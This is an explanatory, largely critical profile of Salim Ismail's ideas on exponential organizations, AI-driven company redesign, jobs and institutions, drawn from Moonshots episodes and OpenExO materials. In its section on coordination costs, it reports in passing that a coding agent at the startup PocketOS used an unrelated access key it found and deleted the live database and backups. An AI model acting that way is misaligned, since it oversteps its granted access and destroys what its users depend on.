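# Salim Ismail on the Moonshots podcast: his views on AI, companies, institutions and risk

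## Who is Salim Ismail, and what is an exponential organization?

Salim Ismail is a technology entrepreneur and business adviser. He is the lead author of *Exponential Organizations*, a 2014 management book about why some young companies outgrow their rivals many times over. He also regularly co-hosts *Moonshots*, a podcast on AI and other fast-moving technologies, where he mainly discusses how AI affects companies and public bodies and how slowly they respond.

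Ismail has a physics degree from the University of Waterloo in Ontario. As a vice president at Yahoo, he built and ran Brickhouse, an internal incubator that developed new products apart from the main business. Google bought his news-aggregation startup, Ångströ, in 2010. He was also the founding executive director of Singularity University, a company that teaches executives about new technology and is not an accredited university. FinSMEs, a business news site, gave this outline in 2017, when Ismail became a partner in Rokk3r Fuel, a Miami venture fund. NACDS's *Salim Ismail*, a speaker biography for the 2026 meeting of the US association of chain drug stores, also lists him as a board member of the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs contests for technical breakthroughs. It describes OpenExO, the company he founded to help businesses apply the book, and lists Procter & Gamble, HP and Visa among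 its clients.

Peter Diamandis, who founded XPRIZE and co-founded Singularity University, hosts *Moonshots*. Ray Data Co's *The Future of Twitter, American Democracy, and AI with Salim Ismail* lists Ismail as a guest on episode 11, in November 2022. By 2026 he was on a fixed panel. The notes to a September episode from Moonshots (2026) list four "mates": Diamandis, Ismail, the venture capitalist Dave Blundin of Link Ventures, and Alexander Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist who founded a company called Reified. Episodes run from about an hour and a half to two and a half hours. Most cover recent technology news, and some include audience questions.

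Diamandis also co-wrote the second edition of the book with Ismail. The two often agree about companies on the show, but they share a school of thought, so these are not two independent opinions.

### The theory

Ismail defines an exponential organization (ExO) as one that has at least ten times the output or impact of its peers because it uses new organizational methods and fast-improving technology. The word "exponential" refers to the technology. Some products get cheaper by a large percentage every year, and the drops compound. In one of Ismail's tables, the price of an equivalent 3D printer falls from $40,000 in 2007 to $100 in 2017. He argues that a company can now grow its organization as fast as its technology if it borrows or rents most of what older firms own.

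The tenfold threshold is loose, because a great many admired firms would meet it if any ratio could be used. Marchese, Gastaldi and Corso (2022) reviewed the idea at the Politecnico di Milano in *Demystifying Exponential Organizations* and found that the measure changes from case to case. The games company Valve is judged on market value (30 times its peers), Google Ventures on its design process (10 times), and Airbnb on listings per employee (90 times).

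The model centres on the massive transformative purpose (MTP), a large stated aim that should inspire people outside the company as well as staff. Google's aim of organizing the world's information is the standard example. Ismail adds ten attributes to the MTP. Five, with the initials SCALE, draw on resources outside the company, and the other five, IDEAS, help a small staff manage what comes in. The descriptions below and the examples from Amazon and Costco follow OpenExO's *The Success Imperative* (2023).

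| Attribute | What the company does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on demand | Uses outside workers in place of employees | Uber and its drivers |
| Community and crowd | Enlists customers and enthusiasts | Amazon, whose customers write the product reviews |
| Algorithms | Automates work and finds patterns in data | Costco, which uses machine learning to cut stock and waste |
| Leveraged assets | Rents or shares instead of owning | Airbnb, which lists other people's rooms |
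| Engagement | Draws outsiders in with games, reputation scores and prizes | Kaggle, which runs contests for data scientists |
| Interfaces | Filters and matches what arrives from outside | Apple's App Store, which screens other firms' programs |
| Dashboards | Gives everyone inside live figures on the business | Amazon, whose leaders steer by daily and weekly reports |
| Experiments | Tests many ideas cheaply and rewards learning | Amazon, where a manager must write four pages to refuse a trial |
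| Autonomy | Lets small teams organize themselves | Valve, where staff choose their own projects |
| Social technologies | Uses shared tools for open, immediate conversation | GitHub, where programmers discuss and merge code |

An organization needs the MTP and at least four of the ten attributes to count as exponential. Ismail says he arrived at the list by interviewing the top 200 "unicorns", startups worth more than a billion dollars, about how they grew so fast. The second edition, *Exponential Organizations 2.0*, kept the model and added eight years of financial results. In *The Rise of the Exponential Organization* (Diamandis, Ismail and Smith, 2023), an interview for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Diamandis and Ismail described the same model of purpose, on-demand staff, dashboards and experiments.

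Such a design may not remove the limits on growth. The economist Edith Penrose argued in 1959 that a firm can expand only as fast as its existing managers can bring new ones up to speed, because it can't buy experience of working together. Ismail's model gets round this by keeping the core small and growing through contractors, users and rented assets. But somebody has to coordinate those outsiders, and that job grows too. His later idea of an organizational singularity, the point at which AI makes coordination so cheap that companies built on hierarchy lose their advantage, can be read as an answer to this problem.

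### The organizational immune system

The attributes were published in 2014, but large companies have not simply copied them. Ismail blames what he calls the organizational immune system, the tendency of an established organization to attack new ideas that threaten what already works. He made this argument outside *Moonshots*, in a 2026 keynote in Toronto reported by Digital Journal. A promising idea can stall in the budget process, in legal review, or because a meeting is never scheduled, without anyone deciding against it. The people involved are doing their jobs properly, since their job is to protect the business that pays everyone's salary.

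His example was the hotel company Marriott, whose people, he said, had every idea that became TripAdvisor, Airbnb and Booking.com but built none of them because the hotels were doing too well to put at risk. He thought Marriott would be worth three times as much if it had spun those businesses out. He contrasted Marriott with a Chinese used-car dealer that uses a machine-learning model to price cars from photographs and engine sounds. The dealer started in 2017 with no older business to protect and, by his account, held 80% of the country's used-car market seven years later. Digital Journal does not name the firm or give a source for the 80% figure.

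The phenomenon is real, and Ismail credits Clayton Christensen in his slides, whose 1997 work on why leading firms fail is the usual reference. But the Marriott story includes only three successes, chosen in hindsight. It leaves out the hundreds of travel startups that failed, which Marriott was right not to build. And even if someone at Marriott had the idea for Airbnb, that wouldn't mean the company could have run it.

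In *The Organizational Singularity*, his keynote slides of August 2026, Ismail advises companies, "Don't transform the core. Outcompete it." OpenExO's own case studies complicate that advice. Microsoft executives had blocked an iPhone version of Office because it might help Apple, a clear example of the immune system. In 2014 the company released it anyway and began opening its software to rival platforms, and its market value rose 7.6 times by the end of 2021. Microsoft made this change within its existing business.

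### The 40-times claim

The speaker biography says that corporations with the ExO attributes "deliver 40x shareholder returns compared to those that don't." The number comes from *The Success Imperative*, which Ismail wrote with Chander Nagpal, a consultant in the OpenExO community. In early 2015, leaders from that community, working with Hult International Business School, scored the Fortune 100, the hundred largest US companies by revenue, on 21 questions worth one to four points each. Nagpal and Ismail then compared the ten highest scorers with the ten lowest over the period from April 2014 to December 2021.

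The figure of 40 is the ratio of two annual growth rates, 24.0% for the combined market value of the top ten and 0.6% for that of the bottom ten. Leaving dividends aside, $100 in the top group became about $530 and $100 in the bottom group became about $105, so the better investment ended up worth only about five times the other. The ratio is also very sensitive to small changes when the lower rate is close to zero. If the bottom ten had grown by 0.3% a year, the headline would have been 80x. *The Exponential Framework* (Lingle, 2019), a slide deck for Ismail's earlier advisory firm ExO Works, gives the bottom ten a rate of minus 1.7%, which yields no meaningful multiple. The figure also omits dividends, so "shareholder returns" is the wrong name for it.

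The median company among the ten highest scorers grew by 13.6% a year, slightly more than the S&P 500 index's 12.9%. OpenExO itself attributes the group's rise to Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Alphabet (Google's parent).

Hindsight and selection could produce most of what remains. OpenExO acknowledges that Ismail and his co-authors drew the attributes from Google, Amazon and Apple, so finding those three at the top of the ranking doesn't test the theory. The scorers were adherents of the theory and knew the reputations of the famous companies they were judging. The measuring period also began almost a year before the scoring. In those months the price of oil fell by more than half, and most of the lowest scorers in Lingle's list are oil, gas and pipeline companies. The study therefore largely compares technology with oil over a period when technology did very well and oil did badly.

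OpenExO replies that industry does not explain the gap and gives two comparisons. Exxon Mobil scored somewhat better than Valero and Phillips 66 and earned higher margins, but Exxon pumps oil, while the other two mostly refine it, which is a lower-margin business. Humana, a top-ten firm, made far more sales per dollar of assets than HCA Healthcare, a bottom-ten firm, but Humana sells insurance, while HCA owns hospitals.

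The bottom group has also changed between accounts. Lingle's list of the lowest scorers includes Costco. Nagpal and Ismail's bottom ten includes Fannie Mae, Cardinal Health, Enterprise Products and INTL FCStone, none of which Lingle lists, and they discuss Costco in another chapter as a low scorer that reformed itself. Because the denominator is only 0.6%, adding or removing one healthy retailer changes the ratio greatly. The sample may be part of the explanation. According to Pereira in *Breakthrough Data*, OpenExO's own account of the study, it combined the Fortune 100 lists of 2014 and 2021, 120 companies in all. Companies were therefore selected partly on their later success.

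The individual scores are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the theory. In Lingle's table IBM has 61.0 points and General Electric 56.6, both ahead of Microsoft at 55.9. By 2021 GE's revenue had fallen by nearly 40% and IBM's by 42%. OpenExO attributes GE's decline to the loss of its exponential attributes after 2015, and Nagpal writes more generally of firms that "ceased to stay exponential" and were disrupted as a result. If a company's score can be revised once it fails, no failure can count against the theory. Ismail has said that a statistical check gave an R-squared of 0.82 between score and stock performance. That would be a close fit, but it seems inconsistent with GE's and IBM's results, and it would not show what caused what.

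The study also doesn't measure what happens to a company that adopts the model. Pereira says OpenExO counted firms whether they had made the moves on their own, taken inspiration from the framework or worked with its community. An OpenExO sales page nevertheless misuses the data by giving the 40x figure as what client companies earn "after our process".

*How exponential organizations outcompete(d) their traditional counterparts (in the past eight years)?* (Kristóf and Nagpal, 2024) presents the same results in a scholarly journal. Kristóf and Nagpal both list OpenExO Research as an affiliation, so this is not independent confirmation. OpenExO's *The Outstanding Performance of ExOs*, an extract from the second edition, gives a smaller advantage of "about 4x", although the figure is 40 in an advertisement on the same page. In the interview that Pereira reports, Ismail told Diamandis that the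 top ten beat the S&P 500 by about 2.1 times. That figure is the fairest summary of the study, and four technology giants account for most of it.

There is little independent research on exponential organizations. Marchese and colleagues searched a large database of scholarly literature for the term "exponential organization" and got nine results, three of them from journals. They write that the link between exponential organizations' methods and performance is correlation, not causation, and ask whether the idea is a "managerial fad". They nevertheless treat it as a way of thinking that helps firms adapt, and credit Ismail with gathering a good deal of evidence on what companies like Google and Airbnb have in common. In *The (In)Human Side of Exponential Organizations*, de Morree (2017) raised a concern about how such companies treat people.

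### What he sells

OpenExO's current products are based on Ismail's forecast about AI. According to OpenExO's *ExO Leap*, the most expensive is the Organizational Singularity Pilot, which costs $120,000 for 90 days. OpenExO's team works with the client to rebuild part of the company. The pilot accepted ten companies from more than 400 applicants. ExO Leap, for those who missed out, costs $7,500 a month, with three months payable in advance. Clients get a coach, a group of other chief executives and working sessions with Ismail, and aim to have one workflow running on AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) within 60 days. OpenExO expects most firms to stay for years. The refund covers only the first month and depends on whether the client has selected, mapped and scored a workflow, not on savings or profits.

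Ismail's keynote promotes this offer. In the August 2026 slides, he reports that 136 founders and chief executives scored their own firms, and he places 31% of those firms in a band called "Survival Risk". The closing slides give the price of ExO Leap and a link for booking a call. Ismail also has a stake as an investor. The *Moonshots* episode notes describe him as a general partner at "Exponential Venture Capital/The Organizational Singularity Fund". A general partner helps run a fund and usually shares in its profits.

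People often sell what they believe in, and advising large companies lets Ismail see inside them in a way most commentators can't. His commercial interests don't count against his forecasts, but they do limit how far readers can rely on his own evidence, because "rebuild now or die" is both his prediction and his sales pitch. The 40-times figure is an example of how OpenExO handles numbers when the two coincide. Claims about urgency need support from data that somebody else collected.

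Ismail's record of forecasts is a better guide to his claims than his motives are. Palo Alto Networks' *Cybersecurity Canon Review* notes that the 2014 book predicted enough solar power within ten years to meet the world's energy needs five times over, with energy becoming essentially free. In 2024, solar panels still supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity. In the interview about the 40-times study, Ismail also predicted that organizations that do not work on ExO principles by the end of this decade "just won't survive".

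## Why does Ismail say AI breaks today's companies, and what does he tell them to do?

Ismail thinks AI is removing the reason large companies exist. He set out his case for an organizational singularity in episode 258 of *Moonshots*, in May 2026, and is writing a book about it. OpenExO's *Organizational Singularity Markdown File (v24)* is a draft meant for readers to explore with an AI system.

Ismail starts from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why companies exist when people could buy what they need from one another. Coase answered that buying has its own costs, because somebody has to find a supplier, agree on a price and enforce the contract. A company saves those costs by hiring people and directing them. But directing people also costs money, and more so as the company grows, so it stops growing when one more task would cost as much to manage inside as to buy outside.

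Ismail claims that AI often makes doing a task cheaper than holding a meeting about it. Suppose a programmer with an AI agent can build a small website feature in an hour. If eight people spend an hour deciding whether to allow it, the decision uses eight times as much paid time as the work. Approval procedures made sense when the work was expensive and a mistake wasted months. Ismail now sees slow human approval as the bottleneck, and he expects companies that keep it to lose to companies that never had it.

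Ismail expects companies to survive as legal containers that bear liability and put a named person behind each important decision. His reason is that an AI agent can approve a loan, but nobody can sue the agent or send it to prison. He calls this gap between what AI can do and what a court can hold it accountable for the fiduciary wedge.

### Does cheaper work mean smaller companies?

Under Coase's theory, the point about meetings doesn't support Ismail's conclusion, because it concerns only the cost of managing work inside a firm. A firm's size also depends on the cost of buying work outside. If AI makes internal management cheaper, firms should grow. In 1937, Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to make firms larger by making it easier to manage people at a distance. Firms shrink only if AI cuts the cost of dealing with outsiders by more than it cuts the cost of internal management.

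Ismail partly addresses outside costs by citing *The Headless Firm*, a 2026 preprint that models companies whose AI agents deal with each other through a shared protocol. Linking each of 100 companies separately to every other takes 4,950 connections, but with a common standard it takes 100, one per company. That would make outside suppliers much easier to use, but connecting to a supplier is only part of the difficulty.

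Oliver Williamson, who won a Nobel prize for work that extended Coase's, was more interested in whether the two sides can rely on each other. A supplier that builds a factory to make parts for one carmaker is stuck with that customer, and the carmaker can come back later and demand a lower price. If the carmaker owns the factory, this problem goes away. AI agents could write the supply contract in seconds, but the carmaker would still be tempted to demand a lower price later. Ownership also settles who decides what to do about events the contract doesn't cover, and no contract covers them all.

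Ismail partly concedes this, writing that the costs "do not vanish; they migrate", from searching and negotiating to judging how far to trust an AI system and checking its output. Yet he also writes that the economic case for the traditional firm collapses. Both statements can be true only if the new costs are small, but he doesn't estimate them, and one of his own examples suggests they can be large. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a startup, ran into a login problem, found an unrelated access key and deleted the company's live database and three months of backups in nine seconds.

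The fiduciary wedge may even favour large firms. A customer who has lost money wants a company that can afford to cover the loss, and a company of three people and a hundred AI agents probably can't.

The draft's best evidence that companies waste effort on coordination comes from Harang Ju of Johns Hopkins University. Ju argues that people must coordinate to get a correct result only when new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Picking out every receipt above $500 needs no coordination, because a new receipt never makes an earlier pick wrong, but two departments that spend from one budget do need to coordinate. Ju classified 65 business workflows and found that 74% needed no coordination, though the share was 42% in a set of 13,417 occupational tasks. Ju also notes that coordination may improve quality even where correctness doesn't require it. But the finding has little to do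 with AI. If most workflows never needed coordination, companies could have dropped it decades ago, and the same obstacles may still prevent them from doing so.

### The edge twin

Ismail believes a company's immune system will block any redesign from within, so he tells the company to build a rival to itself, called an edge twin. The twin is a small AI-native copy of one part of the business, with three to five people and a group of AI agents. It sits outside the normal structure, reports directly to the chief executive and takes over one workflow at a time. Companies with 50 or fewer employees can skip the twin and redesign themselves in place. Ismail advises against hiring a traditional consultancy to build the twin, although OpenExO sells similar help.

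In the August slides, Ismail divides the work into six steps he calls REWRITE. He recommends starting with suppliers' invoices, because there are many of them, the data are orderly and mistakes are easy to count. The table applies the steps to invoices, using details from the draft.

| Step | What the company does | With invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Backcast | Describes the company it would build from scratch with AI, then works backward | Decides that agents will handle routine invoices and people will see only the exceptions |
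| Assess | Scores its readiness on eight dimensions | Checks whether its records are usable and whether managers will let an agent approve anything |
| Extract | Records how people actually do the work | Interviews accounts staff about unwritten rules and lists every data source |
| Strip | Removes approvals that exist only out of habit | Drops the sign-off on small invoices that match an order |
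| Build | Runs the twin beside the old process, then closes the old one | Puts the same invoices through both systems for at least 30 days |
| Rewire | Reorganizes around small teams and repeats | Moves on to expense claims and purchase requests |

In the finished system, a $4,200 invoice from a known supplier arrives by email. One agent reads it, a second compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record, and a third approves it because everything matches and the amount is under $10,000. Other software then schedules the payment, and the whole process takes eight seconds. Larger invoices go to an accounts analyst up to $50,000, the financial controller up to $250,000 and the finance chief above that. If a supplier with a $50,000 contract bills $187,000, the controller gets the file and spends about six minutes on it. Ismail puts the fiduciary wedge into practice by giving every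 agent a named human owner.

Ismail claims a tenfold gain, from 1,200 invoices a month per employee to 12,000. A company with 30,000 invoices a month would need 2.5 people instead of 25. He names no company that achieved this, and his starting figures are inconsistent. He says the old process takes 11 minutes of staff time per invoice, so 1,200 invoices would take 220 hours, far more than one person works in a month. His example is a proposed design, and a sensible one, with low spending limits, full records and the old process kept as a fallback.

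The third step is awkward for staff because, as Ismail admits, they are helping to build their own replacements when they explain how they do their jobs. He advises companies to be open about this and to offer help with the transition during the interviews, not afterwards.

The firm Alloy Partners objects that middle managers do work that no organization chart records, such as carrying knowledge between teams, and that a company that removes them may see its innovation collapse two or three years later. Ismail replies that companies should move this work into the AI system first and move the people afterwards. But his minimum trial, with both processes running side by side, lasts 30 to 90 days, which is too short to detect damage that takes two years to appear.

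Ismail expects most edge twins to fail, as most startups do, and warns companies not to judge the method by a failure. That makes the method hard to test. He does make one testable prediction, which is that by 2028 companies with separate twins will have done better than companies that switched on a software vendor's agents inside the existing organization.

The company chooses what to replace next by running what he calls a self-disruption probe. Its agents simulate an AI-native competitor and raise an alert if that competitor could run a function at least 30% more cheaply and with at least 50% fewer people. If a function costs $10 million a year and employs 40 people, a rival that needed $5 million and 22 people would not trigger the alert, because it would use only 45% fewer people, even though it could do the work for half the cost. The headcount condition makes the test worse, because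 customers care about price rather than headcount. The simulation may also miss things a real newcomer would have to obtain, such as licences and customers' trust.

### How many jobs would be left?

In episode 258 Ismail forecast that an average company will need only 20% to 25% of its staff, and that many new companies will offset the loss. A firm of 1,000 people would shrink to between 200 and 250, so it would take four or five firms of the smaller size to employ the original 1,000. If the new firms had ten people each, it would take 75 to 80 of them to employ everyone the old firm let go.

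Cheaper coordination can't explain a cut this large. Ismail says companies traditionally have one manager for every six staff. At that ratio, managers make up about a sixth of a company, so removing all of them would leave more than 80% of the jobs. The forecast therefore depends on agents also doing most of the ordinary work. That may happen, but Coase's theory gives no reason to expect it.

In episode 46, in 2023, Ismail argued that automation need not reduce employment, using the example of cash machines and bank tellers, which the economist James Bessen made well known. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban bank branch in the United States went from about 20 tellers to 13, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened 43% more of them in cities, which nearly made up for the lost jobs. The example supports Ismail's present forecast much less well. Opening 50% more branches would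 offset a one-third cut in tellers per branch, but offsetting the cut he now expects would take four or five times as many firms, all of which would need customers. Teller numbers also fell eventually, once people could bank online and needed branches less.

Ismail's draft also contains evidence against his expectation that new firms will make up for lost jobs. He cites modelling by David Shrier of Imperial College London, who estimates that the United States is already missing about 19 million jobs that its economic growth would normally have created. That number looks too high, since it is more than a tenth of all US employment, but Ismail can't rely on it and also expect new firms to fill the gap.

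### What changed between March and August 2026

Ismail's message to middle managers changed during the year. In a March 2026 summary of his thesis, OpenExO recast them as "exception handlers", who deal with the cases that agents can't, and described this as a move into higher-value roles. Ismail said much the same in May. In the August slides, he described the "middle 60%" of staff as capable coordinators whose work is exactly what AI compresses. He called it a "category error dressed as opportunity" to tell them that they are now exception handlers.

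Ismail is more candid in his later position. In the draft he adds "without training" to that sentence and proposes six to twelve months of practice, with funding. But in his example of a regional sales director, the redesigned job needs a tenth as many people, so if companies trained ten directors for it, nine would still have no post. More people might keep a post than he thinks, though, because somebody has to supervise the agents. The Bleeding Edge's *Architected around intelligence, not hierarchy* (2026), a mostly favourable article about episode 258, includes the objection that these supervisors are "functionally indistinguishable from middle management with a new job title".

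He also replaced the parts of the framework. In March, he replaced the ten attributes of the original ExO model with six pillars, whose initials spell IMPACT. By August, he had replaced those with ten characteristics, whose initials spell DRIVE and SHAPE. In March, REWRITE had seven steps, one for each letter, starting with removing old constraints and with governance of the agents sixth. The August version starts with defining the destination and has governance running from the first day, which is an improvement.

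Ismail calls the present sequence "non-negotiable", but a company that started in March followed a different one. Quick revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, and client results could show whether the new version works better. The Bleeding Edge noted in May that the companies in his pilot had reported no results.

### The evidence from companies

Ismail's own data come from 136 people who scored their firms before his August session. On average they gave 6.7 out of 10 for AI's place in leadership and 3.4 for its authority to decide. They had chosen to attend a talk on this subject, so they don't represent companies in general. Ismail describes them as founders and CEOs, but he also reports scores from transformation and AI officers. Scores differed by role, with CEOs rating their firms 49.4 out of 80 on average and these officers around 35.

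Ismail interprets the score of 3.4 as a sign that leaders are failing to act on what they already know. A low score on that question means managers still sign off on decisions, and some of them should keep doing so if the fiduciary wedge is real.

His main success story is Klarna, the Swedish payments company, which he says replaced 700 customer-service workers with AI and gained $40 million. Klarna's February 2024 announcement was more careful. It said the company's AI assistant was doing work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents, and forecast that this would add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost-cutting had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting customer-service workers again. It kept the assistant, and by late 2025 it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had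 saved $60 million. The savings seem real, but Klarna found that it had cut human service too far.

Klarna made this change in its main business, without an edge twin. So did Block, the payments company Ismail uses as his current example. Sequoia Capital's *Jack Dorsey* recounts that Dorsey, Block's chief executive, cut 40% of the staff and rebuilt the company around an AI "intelligence layer". Sequoia is not a neutral source, since its partner Roelof Botha sits on Block's board. Ismail tells companies with more than 50 employees that redesigning the core will fail, yet Klarna and Block, two of his leading examples, redesigned theirs. His example of a large edge twin is Erica, Bank of America's virtual assistant, which handles customers' requests alongside the bank's existing operations but has not replaced them.

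Only a minority of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau surveys, though the share is well above average in the information sector, which includes software and publishing. Ismail cites an April 2026 McKinsey finding that more than 80% of firms see no effect of AI on their profits.

Ismail's explanation is that companies add AI to old procedures. He compares them with factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and gained little until they rearranged the floor around a separate motor for each machine. McKinsey's figure fits that explanation, but it would also fit if AI were still too unreliable or too expensive for much of the work. Ismail accepts that some projects fail for those reasons. Even in his factory example, the change took about four decades.

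He expects companies to move much faster than that. His timetable is months for software and marketing, one to three years for manufacturing and retail, and three to seven years for regulated sectors such as banking and healthcare. At each company, he expects the twin to take 18 to 30 months to become cheaper than the operation it replaces, and the company pays for both in the meantime. In episode 258 Diamandis said the change would take one to two years. If Diamandis is right, many companies that follow Ismail's plan will run out of time before their twin becomes cheaper. Ismail's longer range fits McKinsey's figure better, and it gives a bank or a hospital time to see how other companies' twins perform before building its own.

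## What does he say about governments and other institutions that change more slowly than AI?

Ismail worries more about governments than about companies. In Info-Tech Research Group's *The AI Comet Has Struck*, a 2026 interview outside *Moonshots*, he said that competition forces companies to adapt or close, but that public bodies face no such pressure. He says about 50 institutions run the world, including legal systems and health care, and that technology is dissolving all of them.

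### Ice, water and steam

Ismail gave his general account in *The 2026 Timeline*, episode 221 of Moonshots (January 2026), where he compared technological change to heating ice. Molecules in ice hold their shape, in water they move more and spread to the edges of the container, and in steam they fly about and are hard to control. He thinks technology is taking one area of life after another through these states.

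His examples include money and messages. People once traded goats and seashells, which didn't travel far. Letters of credit and the gold standard let money flow more widely, and he says that with Bitcoin it has become steam. Messages went from pigeons and smoke signals to the post, and then to emails and tweets, which arrive everywhere at once and can't be called back by the sender.

Ismail worries that "stable structures don't form in a vapor state." He cited Occupy Wall Street and the Arab Spring, protest movements that spread quickly in 2011 and, in his view, left no structures behind. Societies then risk falling back on their old arrangements. He suggested that the next state should be plasma, very hot but aligned, and admitted that the metaphor starts to fail there. He said little about how new institutions form after old ones break down.

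The Arab Spring partly supports him. Tunisia did adopt a new constitution in 2014 and hold several free elections, but President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021 and has since ruled largely alone. Money and messaging fit his argument less well. Bitcoin is more rigid than most state currencies, with a limit of 21 million coins and rules that its users have barely changed since 2009, and email still runs on a standard from 1982.

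Wissner-Gross took the opposite side in the same episode, arguing that engineers hide each layer of complexity beneath a simpler one, so people using the top layer notice less and less of what changes below. Car engines changed for decades while people used cars in much the same way, and a driverless car will still be recognizable as a car. Diamandis agreed, but only as long as the technology keeps working and society is stable enough to keep the electricity on.

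Ismail replied that cars are as wide as a horse and buggy because the roads were already that size, and that people still type on the QWERTY keyboard. Wissner-Gross rightly called this an "adjacent point" about being trapped by the past. If road widths and keyboards survive every change in the technology around them, they are evidence for stable layers, though they also show that a stable layer can be a bad one.

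A better answer would have been that Wissner-Gross was talking about people who use a product, while Ismail was talking about the institutions around it. A passenger may hardly notice that a taxi has no driver, but the driver who lost the job will, and so will the judge who has to decide who pays after a crash. Diamandis's condition also supports this answer, because courts and power grids are among the lower layers that users depend on.

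### Democracy, education, journalism and the courts

Ismail told Info-Tech Research Group that democracy is breaking because it has to persuade a whole population before it can decide anything, and the world now changes too fast for that. He said countries therefore turn to strong leaders who can decide quickly, such as Donald Trump and Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro, and end up subject to one person's whims. But voters have many reasons to choose such leaders, and he gave no evidence that the pace of technology is the main one. Brazilians also voted Bolsonaro out in 2022. Democracies can move fast when legislators agree on the need. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package two weeks after the president declared a national emergency.

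He is blunter about education. When a listener asked in episode 221 whether to send a child to college, he answered "absolutely no." He expects four-year degrees to be replaced by something like apprenticeships, in which students earn credentials by building things. He argued that universities train people for jobs, but nobody knows what a job will look like even two years from now. He has predicted that his son, then 14, won't go to university because the system will implode first, so this forecast can be checked in about 2030. When Diamandis objected that young people would need somewhere else to socialize, Ismail suggested summer camps.

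But if nobody knows what jobs will exist, it's unclear whether an apprenticeship prepares people for them better than a degree does. A broad education may be the safer choice. Full-time US workers with a bachelor's degree still earn roughly two-thirds more than those who stopped at high school, although part of that gap comes from differences in who goes to college. Ismail is more moderate about schools. He praised Alpha School, a private chain that uses software to teach a day's academic work in 90 minutes to two hours, and he expects teachers to become more valuable as mentors.

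He says less about journalism, which he calls broken. He blames a survival instinct that makes people ten times more attentive to bad news than to good, and says broadcasters exploit it. That may explain why the news is gloomy, but it applied just as much to newspapers a century ago. The loss of advertising income to Google and Facebook would have been a stronger example of technology dissolving an institution. He also includes legal systems on his list but doesn't describe how they are failing.

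Ismail also thinks governments guide policy by the wrong measure, gross domestic product (GDP), which is the market value of everything a country produces. In episode 221 he argued that a cure for breast cancer would lower GDP by ending half a million dollars of treatment per patient. Blundin warned that governments would invest too little in AI as a result. But people and insurers would spend much of the saved money on other things, and many patients would go back to work, so GDP might not fall. Ismail is right, though, that GDP wouldn't measure the main benefit of a cure, which is that the patients would live.

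### What he would put in their place

Ismail advises governments, as he does companies, to build something new outside the existing structure and gradually move work over to it. His model is Dubai, whose free zones have lighter rules for businesses, so the government can try a policy there and extend it if it works. He admits this is harder for public bodies, which need audit trails and openness and don't like taking risks.

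His best example is planning permission for wind turbines in Colorado. He said officials needed two years to check a site against flight paths, water mains and power lines, until an applicant put all of these on a digital map and cut the check to 30 seconds. He didn't name the applicant or the agency. Software can speed up that kind of check, but it can't settle a dispute with neighbours who don't want to look at a turbine.

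He goes too far when he applies this to the whole of government. He once proposed a talk to Republican leaders on how to cut the cost of government tenfold. More than half of US federal spending goes to pensions, health care and interest on debt, and better software can't cut those payments by 90%. Universal basic income, which he also supports, would add to them. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3 trillion a year, more than 40% of what the federal government now spends.

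Ismail thinks governments will have no choice but to adopt a basic income, although he has "very little confidence" that they can manage the change. When asked in episode 221 whether governments will step in if AI takes too many jobs, he said, "The really stupid ones will," because the market will move so fast that people will have adjusted before any measure takes effect. This is hard to reconcile with his view on basic income, since people who had already adjusted wouldn't need one.

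In episode 234 of Moonshots, *Anthropic vs. The Pentagon, Claude Outpaces ChatGPT, and Consulting Gets Replaced* (2026), Blundin objected that once most voters live on government payments, every candidate will promise to raise them and to send the money to their own supporters. Ismail answered that a universal income goes to everyone equally. That deals with favouritism, but candidates could still outbid each other on the amount. Small trials can't show what would happen to taxes, prices or elections if everyone got the money. In one such trial, the US nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years and found that they worked a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group.

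Ismail wants to fix democracy by making states smaller. He told Info-Tech Research Group that small countries handled the pandemic very well while big ones "failed miserably," and he expects city states with their own solar power, vertical farms and satellite internet to replace nations. His pandemic evidence is weak. Bulgaria and North Macedonia, with fewer than ten million people between them, had some of the world's highest death rates, while Japan, with more than 120 million, had one of the lowest among rich countries.

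City states would also make another of his proposals harder to carry out. In episode 234 he called for a conference on AI like the one at Bretton Woods in 1944, where 44 countries agreed on rules for the postwar monetary system. With city states, more governments would have to agree, and a single city would have little power over an AI company based somewhere else.

### The Pentagon and the public backlash

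The panel also discussed a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. As Diamandis described it, the department wanted Anthropic to remove safeguards against using its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, which put $200 million of contracts at risk. Officials also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would have stopped defence contractors from doing business with it.

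Ismail didn't take a side. He said that AI companies were becoming "moral actors" in geopolitics and that the ethical debate had moved from theory into contracts. He was upset that the two sides were arguing in public. "Figure this out in private," he said. But if a company and a ministry settle such questions privately by contract, citizens have no say in whether their government uses AI to watch them. The dispute also fits poorly with a prediction he had borrowed in episode 221 from the journalist Diane Francis, that within a few years nobody will be able to tell the biggest technology companies and nations apart.

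He attributes public hostility to AI mainly to fear. He told Info-Tech Research Group that people have a fight-or-flight reaction to unfamiliar technology such as driverless cars and want to ban it until it is safe, even though drunk drivers kill people now. He said that if he could wave a wand, he would cut out everyone's amygdala, a part of the brain that helps detect threats.

Some opposition to AI has little to do with fear. In episode 234 Diamandis brought up US farmers who had turned down between $33 million and $80 million for land that technology companies wanted for data centres. Ismail replied that the land, about 40,000 acres, was half the size of Washington, DC, and "not a big deal." It is closer to the size of the whole city, but he is right that this is a tiny part of the country. He added that vertical farming would solve the problem, which is doubtful because indoor farms,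 like data centres, use a great deal of electricity. The farmers may have understood the situation and simply preferred their farms to the money.

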